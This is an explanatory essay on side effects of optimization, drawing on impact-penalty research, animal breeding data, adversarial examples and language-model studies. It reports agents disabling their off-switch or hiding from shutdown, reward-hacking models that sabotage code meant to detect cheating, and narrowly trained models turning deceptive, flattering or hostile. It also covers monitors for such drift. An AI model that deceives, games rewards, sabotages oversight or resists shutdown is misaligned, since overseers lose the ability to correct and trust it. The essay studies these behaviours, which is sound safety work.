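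If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic system must also undervalue each of them, because any it still rated perfect would tie with the worst state for first place. With a million states, 1,000 of them perfect, the system must disagree with people about at least 1,001 states, which are the perfect ones and the worst one. This result assumes that people's values have at least three levels.

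In a second model, states and values are continuous, and the test allows small disagreements everywhere and larger ones in a small share of cases. Some catastrophic system passes this test no matter how strict it is. The proof adds a spike to people's values at the worst state, and the spike is too narrow for the test to detect.

The third model is closer to the neglected-attributes theorem, but the system values everything that people value and only trades those things off at different rates. A restaurant's system might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A state is on the *frontier* if no change can improve one attribute without worsening another. Cross and colleagues proved that some system of this kind drives human value down to η or below exactly when some frontier state is worth η or less to people.

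A system that makes different trade-offs than people would often does much less harm than this worst case. Suppose that attributes a and b can't fall below zero, and that a² + b² can't exceed 100. If people value 2a + b and the system maximizes a + 2b, it chooses a state worth 17.9 to people, when the best possible is 22.4. Another system that also values both attributes could choose a = 0 and b = 10, which is worth only 10 to people.

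All three results prove that a bad system can *exist*, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spike in the second proof as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, researchers would need to know how probable each set of values is after training.

The likelihood of harm also depends on the base distribution. Suppose training mistakenly gives the highest value to one state chosen at random. If that state is drawn from ordinary factory plans, the system will pursue an ordinary plan, but if it is drawn from all possible arrangements of the factory's atoms, the system will almost certainly pursue a lethal one.

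The starting point also affects how much optimization it takes to do harm. One of the paper's optimizers multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × value), where k is the optimizer's power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four railway settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash rises from 25 percent to 70 percent at k = 10. If a crash starts with a probability of one in a million and the other settings share the rest equally, k = 10 raises that probability to only about seven in a million. The chance of a crash then doesn't reach 50 percent until k = 127. People might notice the flaw before then, but *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal presentation of the paper, says the work models systems that developers align once and don't correct after deployment.

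### Learned values

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that values learned from examples probably go wrong less badly than values someone writes down. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine learning system trained on faces usually produces something that looks like a face. Similarly, a written list of values might leave out consciousness, but a system that learned from human behaviour would be unlikely to.

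Critics reply that the face generators in this analogy imitate typical faces. If someone searched for the image that a face detector rated highest, the result might be grotesque. Defenders answer that developers don't have to use their systems that way. The analogy therefore supports systems that imitate what people do more strongly than systems that search hard for the highest score. Even for the second kind, learned values are more reassuring than a random draw from possible goals, because they contain a lot of information about what people want.

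### Penalties on side effects

If ordinary outcomes are safe, designers might try to keep an AI system's results close to them by penalizing every change it makes beyond its task. They wouldn't need to list all the possible harms. But almost any action changes almost everything slightly, so they have to decide how to measure change.

Suppose that any useful work shifts each of 10,000 measurements by a hundredth of a standard deviation. These changes add up to 100. Raising the pressure in one gas line by 16 standard deviations adds only 16, so a limit strict enough to prevent that would also forbid useful work. Squaring the changes before adding them solves this problem, because the total is then 1 for the useful work and 256 for the gas line. But raising the levels of a thousand toxic dusts by 0.154 standard deviations each would then score slightly lower than painting one wall a colour five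 standard deviations from the usual. No formula can get both cases right without some information about which changes matter.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised this difficulty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They give a system the objective u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They measure impact against a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the system on. The two worlds differ in the position of almost every particle. Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that an AI's choice of breakfast for one unpredictable voter could decide a close election, yet this shouldn't count as a high impact.

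In one proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values defines a cell, and R is the largest change in any cell's probability caused by turning on the system. They hope that a system couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these measurements.

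This formula has a flaw in high dimensions. With 1,000 independent measurements, each equally likely to fall into any of ten ranges, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. A system that permanently forced one measurement into a single range would change the probability of any cell by at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if that measurement was the oxygen level, the penalty would be negligible unless μ was astronomically large. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that other versions could work, but they would also need to separate important changes from trivial ones.

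Setting μ is difficult too. Designers could start with a very large value, so that the system does nothing, and lower it until the system acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system might jump from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between. A low-impact system would also not deflect an asteroid, since that would greatly change the future. People want a low *negative* impact, so designers still have to specify which changes are bad.

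### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact differently. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives an agent several extra goals and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve them. For an action a, the penalty is

|Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + … + |Q_N(a) − Q_N(nothing)|

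Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could obtain on extra goal i after taking action a, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same total after doing nothing for one step. The agent's objective is its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. The designers rescale the penalty so that the units of the extra goals don't matter. Breaking a versatile machine would interfere with many goals, so the penalty would be large.

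The designers still have to choose a comparison. If they compare each state with the starting state, the agent is penalized when a clock's hands move. If they compare it with what would have happened had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back afterwards to cancel its impact. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with doing nothing at each step. They penalize increases in ability as well as decreases. Staying on makes an agent's goals easier to achieve, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalize an agent for hiding to avoid being switched off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step comparison but penalizes only negative effects, so it lacks that protection.

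Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. Five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complex environments.

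One version of the agent still disabled its off-switch because it compared each action with doing nothing for only one step, which left time to disable the switch later. If the agent's only extra goal is to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1 under this comparison, but about 250 if the comparison is with being switched off. One remedy is to give the agent a model of its environment so that it can look several steps ahead.

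Designers who use random goals still have to choose dimensions, because the goals assign rewards to states and the designers decide what a state includes. In a grid world, a state might record the positions of the agent, a crate and a wall. If the description of a factory left out the air in the workers' lungs, random goals would not protect that air, however many were used.

Real environments make this harder. *Low impact agency* (2023) concluded that researchers still had trouble even defining low impact. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) notes that existing impact measures need an observable environment and apply mainly to simple ones, such as grid worlds.

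Two experiments from 2026 instead penalized harms or actions that the designers had specified. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. When favours were designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The penalty also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the safety gain came from helping less.

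*RLVP* (2026) avoided this problem by penalizing particular actions that a program could check. Compared with training on outcomes alone, adding the penalty reduced destructive actions by a factor of six and led the agent to issue more productive commands. The paper recommends such a penalty only if task success remains the main source of reward and the agent is also rewarded for the safe alternative, which must be easy to discover early in training and hard to fake.

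These penalties work because someone has already said what counts as harm. In their paper on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually rule out any particular failure after finding it, but can't list every possible failure in advance. In the factory, a penalty based on the safety manager's list would cover the gas line but not the narrow corridor, which nobody had listed.

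## Measured side effects of selection in animals, image classifiers and language models

The engineers could test the correlation premise by comparing winning plans with random ones. Animal breeders have made similar comparisons for decades by keeping a line of unselected animals beside the selected one. AI researchers now do much the same when they train a model on one behaviour and measure many others. We can use such comparisons to learn which unscored dimensions changed, by how much, and whether the changes did harm.

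### The breeder's equation

Suppose breeders let only the heaviest chickens reproduce. Some of those birds are heavy because of their genes, but others had better feed or better luck, which their chicks won't inherit. The *heritability* of a trait, written h², is the share of its variance that comes from inherited differences. If the chosen parents are heavier than the flock's average by S, their offspring will be heavier than average by about

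R = h²S

This is the breeder's equation. The version for many traits is

R = Gβ

R now lists the changes in all the traits, and β lists how strongly the breeders select for each trait directly. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Two traits have a genetic covariance if the same genes affect both, or if the genes involved are so close together on a chromosome that offspring tend to inherit them together. If breeders select only for weight, every entry in β except the one for weight is zero, but each trait that has a genetic covariance with weight still changes.

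Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the change per generation in a single unselected trait as

i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the parents' advantage on the selected trait in standard deviations, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. The formula gives the same correlated shift as in the factory example, reduced because offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage. Suppose weight is 40 percent heritable, susceptibility to disease is 10 percent heritable, and their genetic correlation is 0.3. Breeding from the heaviest fifth raises susceptibility by 0.08 standard deviations in one generation, too small a change to notice. If the quantities in the formula stay the same, susceptibility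 rises by 1.7 standard deviations in 20 generations.

Breeders can't find the genetic correlation just by comparing animals. If some farms feed and house their chickens better than others, the heaviest birds may also be the healthiest, even if the genes for fast growth weaken immunity. In that case, selecting for weight would increase disease.

### Chickens and dairy cows

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams in 1996. Selection accounts for 85 to 90 percent of the increase in their weight. Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications to find out what else changed in farm animals:

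| Measurement | Birds selected for growth | Comparison birds |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers that died by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Broilers with a disorder of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Defective eggs laid by broiler hens | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Turkeys that died in an outbreak of a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |

The first two rows compare a commercial strain from 1991 with unselected birds descended from a 1957 population. The two groups had different ancestors, so selection for growth may not explain the whole difference. The comparison hens in the third row came from a line selected for *low* weight, which probably widens the gap.

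Some traits hardly changed under selection. Two kinds of immune cell worked about as well in fast-growing broilers as in unselected ones, although the fast-growing birds produced fewer antibodies. In one pig experiment, five generations of selection for and against growth had no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs.

The choice of score also mattered. Breeders selected one line of broilers for weight and another for needing less feed per kilogram of growth. Both goals make meat cheaper, but 28 percent of the males in the weight line had severe cases of the leg disorder, compared with 3 percent in the feed line. Death rates were 7.4 and 2.0 percent, respectively.

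The results for dairy cows are less dramatic. In one experiment, Jersey cows selected for milk yield gave 19 percent more milk in their first lactation than a control line. They took 110 days to become pregnant again after calving, and the controls took 99. Of ten estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and udder infection, nine lie between 0.18 and 0.57, but one is −0.40. The correlations for ovarian cysts are slightly negative, so selecting for milk should make cysts a little rarer.

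Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable side effects, so their review doesn't show what share of all traits got worse. They expect there are desirable side effects too. They explain the harmful ones by a trade-off in which an animal that puts more resources into growth or milk has less left for resisting disease and stress. They predict that traits outside the breeding goal will lose resources first. Better feeding can ease the trade-off until resources run short again, according to *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, a review of dairy cow welfare.

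Breeders eventually added some of the neglected traits to the score. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service, reports that dairy cows became less fertile while breeders concentrated on production. From about 2000, breeders gave much more weight to health and reproduction, and DNA-based selection has made this easier since about 2010.

In the example with weight and disease, breeders can keep susceptibility constant by also selecting for resistance. Under the breeder's equation, this reduces the gain in weight by 22 percent if the two traits are uncorrelated in the animals they observe. But breeders can do this only after they have identified the trait and found a way to measure it.

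### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents by how calmly they reacted to people. The foxes became tame within a few generations. They also became known for white patches, curly tails and floppy ears, and for changes in their hormones and breeding seasons. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces a set of traits found in domestic animals.

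In 1999, Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported that 12.4 percent of the tame foxes had a white star on the head, compared with 0.7 percent of farm foxes not bred for tameness. Curled tails occurred in 9.4 percent of the tame foxes and 0.8 percent of the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous of these side effects, were hardly more common in the tame foxes, at 0.23 percent compared with 0.17 percent. None of these three changes is obviously harmful.

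In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed the usual account by tracing the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs show friendly foxes with white patches there decades before Belyaev began. The experiment therefore did not create these traits from scratch in wild animals. Trut and colleagues rejected the criticism the following year.

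The Canadian origin does not rule out a correlated response, because the breeder's equation only concerns variation that a population already has. Selection for tameness could still have made white stars more common, but so could chance, since a few founders with white stars can have many descendants in a small herd. Researchers could separate the two explanations by selecting for tameness in several herds started from the same stock. A correlated response would tend to change the frequency of white stars in the same direction in all the herds, while chance would change it in different directions.

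### Random and chosen changes to an image

Breeders rarely search for harmful combinations of traits on purpose. Research on image classifiers shows how much difference a deliberate search makes. A classifier represents a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the pixels, often about 150,000 dimensions. If the point moves across a boundary, the classifier gives the picture a different label.

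Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the picture. A change of length r straight towards the boundary is enough to cause an error. A change in a random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of its length brings the picture closer to the boundary, so it must be about √d times as long to cause an error. With 150,000 dimensions, that is a factor of about 390.

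Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also considered a search limited to m randomly chosen directions and their combinations, where the shortest change that causes an error is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. If m is 1 percent of d, the factor is only ten.

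They tested this formula on four neural networks, using 1,000 images for each. Even when they limited the search to 1 percent of the dimensions, the average result was within 10 percent of the prediction. In one example, random noise, a partly chosen change and a fully chosen change each made a network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, but only the random noise was easy to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few pixels or is correlated between pixels. Its predictions were again accurate for deep networks.

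For a flat boundary, the calculation separates the size of a change from its direction:

| Share of the change that points at the nearest error | Length needed to cause the error |
|---|---|
| 100% | r |
| 10% | 10r |
| 1% | 100r |
| 0.26% (typical of a random direction) | about 390r |

The classifier can therefore mislabel a picture almost identical to the original, even though it correctly labels others that are far from it. But in the experiments with chosen changes, the researchers were searching for errors. An optimizer pursuing some other score gets the same advantage only if raising that score also moves the option towards the error. A 10 percent alignment would cut the required distance from 390r to 10r. With 150,000 dimensions, an alignment that large would almost never arise by chance, so it would need a cause, such as a safety margin that reduces output.

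### Longer answers and flattery

In preference training, developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model rates highly. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. Unnecessary length wastes readers' time but is rarely dangerous.

Flattery can do more damage because it may confirm false beliefs. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. Stronger optimization against a reward model increased some forms of flattery and reduced others.

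In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery is a harm-relevant dimension, and an engineer could have predicted that rewarding high ratings would increase it.

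### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Other side effects were harder to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the trained model sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

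The size of the measured effect depends on how the questions were chosen. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a larger test. GPT-4o's score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and its score for general misalignment by 13.4. But of 12 open models, each trained twice, only two were more misaligned both times than the same models trained on secure code. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned. That is less surprising, because the test includes questions about people's safety, which overlap with the subject of the training.

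More recent studies have tried to exclude the training subject from the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from a model's internal activity before the narrow training.

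Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They trained each of eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and removed test questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in a behaviour's rate divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5:

| Behaviour | Average score over the eight models | Highest score for any model |
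|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| False statements | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Hostility towards humans | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Dangerous content | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Flattery | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the content of the bad answers must have caused most of the change. Deception changed most, although its rate was already between 46 and 70 percent before training. From a starting rate of 50 percent, a score of 0.43 means an increase to about 71 percent.

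The results vary widely between models. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57, but it also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Its unusual architecture may have limited the effect of the training method, so its stability doesn't prove that its good behaviour is robust.

A single measure of misalignment would have hidden much of this. Domingues and colleagues also gave every trained model the eight questions from the original study, and found 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates of misaligned answers. In 68 percent of those pairs, the models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

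### Cheating on tests

In Betley's experiment, the training data contained bad behaviour from the start. A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to the factory contest. It examined *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, rewarding it for passing the tests.

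When the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on all the study's measures of misalignment. When asked to write code for detecting this cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but not on many tasks where it acted as an agent. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that could be exploited and told the model about the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

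When the instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The relation between cheating and sabotage therefore depended on the instructions, whereas an entry in the breeders' table G would be fixed. One explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of character it is meant to be, and that cheating against instructions implies a worse character than cheating with permission.

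### A covariance table for language models

The closest equivalent to the breeders' table comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They encouraged 24 traits one at a time in three models, and measured the other 23 each time. They did this with instructions, examples in the prompt, training on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers for showing the trait.

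In a typical run, the other 23 traits moved on average about 27 percent as far as the intended one. Combined into a single distance, these unintended movements come to at least 1.3 times the intended movement, though this overstates the total if several of the traits measure nearly the same thing.

Training for some harmless-looking traits also increased harmful ones in all three models. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Training it to say it was sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. But the sample answers also contained hints of other traits, so some of these increases may come from the answers and not from any link between traits inside the model.

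As with the foxes, some traits moved regardless of what the researchers selected for. Training Qwen3.5-9B on answers chosen to encourage nothing in particular shifted its traits about half as much as the typical side effect. Across many runs, the model drifted back towards its base model, becoming less caring towards users and refusing fewer harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues saw almost no such drift in their comparison models, perhaps because their training changed the models in much smaller steps.

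G is symmetric, so with the same selection intensity, selecting for weight moves disease by as many standard deviations as selecting for disease moves weight. Hunter and colleagues found that this rule predicted side effects poorly for training on sample answers, with a correlation of 0.18 between predicted and measured shifts, and better for reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning, like breeding, selects among variants that already exist, while sample answers can introduce new behaviour.

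Engineers can predict which traits will change by running the same training on another model, which gave a correlation of 0.71 with the measured side effects. A forecast from Claude Opus 5.5 correlated at only about 0.35, and predictions based on how traits go together in people correlated at 0.32. The harm-relevant side effects are therefore hard to list without running an experiment.

### Directions inside the model

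Researchers can also look for side effects in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, studied malice, flattery and making up facts in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they compared a model's activity when it showed the trait with its activity when it didn't. The average difference gives a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The further training moved a model along one of these directions, the more the trait tended to change in its answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

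*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven such directions in four models. One combination of them accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in how training moved the models. Models that moved along it mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The effective number of dimensions was therefore small, and training could shift several harm-relevant traits together.

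Training on ordinary mathematics problems moved two of the models in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far, so movement in this direction did not by itself show danger. The distance moved was not a reliable guide either. Two versions of the same Llama model had moved almost equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4 percent of the time and the other 29 percent.

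The full pattern across all seven directions did much better. Nghiem and colleagues tested it on 468 snapshots from training runs with three new datasets. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. Their monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. The monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

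### What happens when selection gets stronger

Most of these experiments involve modest amounts of selection or training, and side effects don't always grow in proportion to it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models repeatedly while training them on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40 with no significant increase in misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply, so testing only at step 8 would have made the training look safe.

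Because of the late onset, stopping training early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. This wouldn't help if developers needed the last few percent of performance, or if the misalignment appeared together with the skill, as it did with medical advice.

It is unclear whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion. The two newest models in their study changed least, possibly because of better safety training or, in one case, the model's architecture.

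In breeding, side effects can limit further selection unless people remove the limit. Breeders made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. In nature, such males would have had fewer offspring, but farmers switched to artificial insemination and selection for weight continued. Breeders also selected broiler chickens intensely for little except weight, and Rauw and colleagues see these birds as an early example of what stronger selection could do to pigs and cattle.

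In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small simulated environments on proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. They also varied how strongly the agents optimized the proxy. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization got stronger.

The paper's explanation is geometric. The agent's possible ways of behaving form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the same space. At first the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further side it reaches. Measurements taken before the first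 turn therefore can't be used on their own to predict how the true reward will change after a turn.

For the same reason, we can't infer from the experiments with animals and language models how often far stronger optimization would be harmful. The experiments do show that selection can unintentionally move harm-relevant dimensions a long way, but also that many dimensions barely move and some move in a good direction. A claim that strong optimization pushes everything people care about to a harmful extreme would need evidence from beyond the range of these experiments.

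Games offer some evidence about very strong optimization when the score covers everything people want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. By convention, players made that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The move helped win the game, and professionals now consider it reasonable. It harmed nobody, because people only wanted the program to win, and a move in Go has few other effects.

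The same collection includes agents that exploited badly designed rewards or broke the limits of their training environments. Dharna and colleagues chose all 26 cases for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate what share of surprising solutions do harm.
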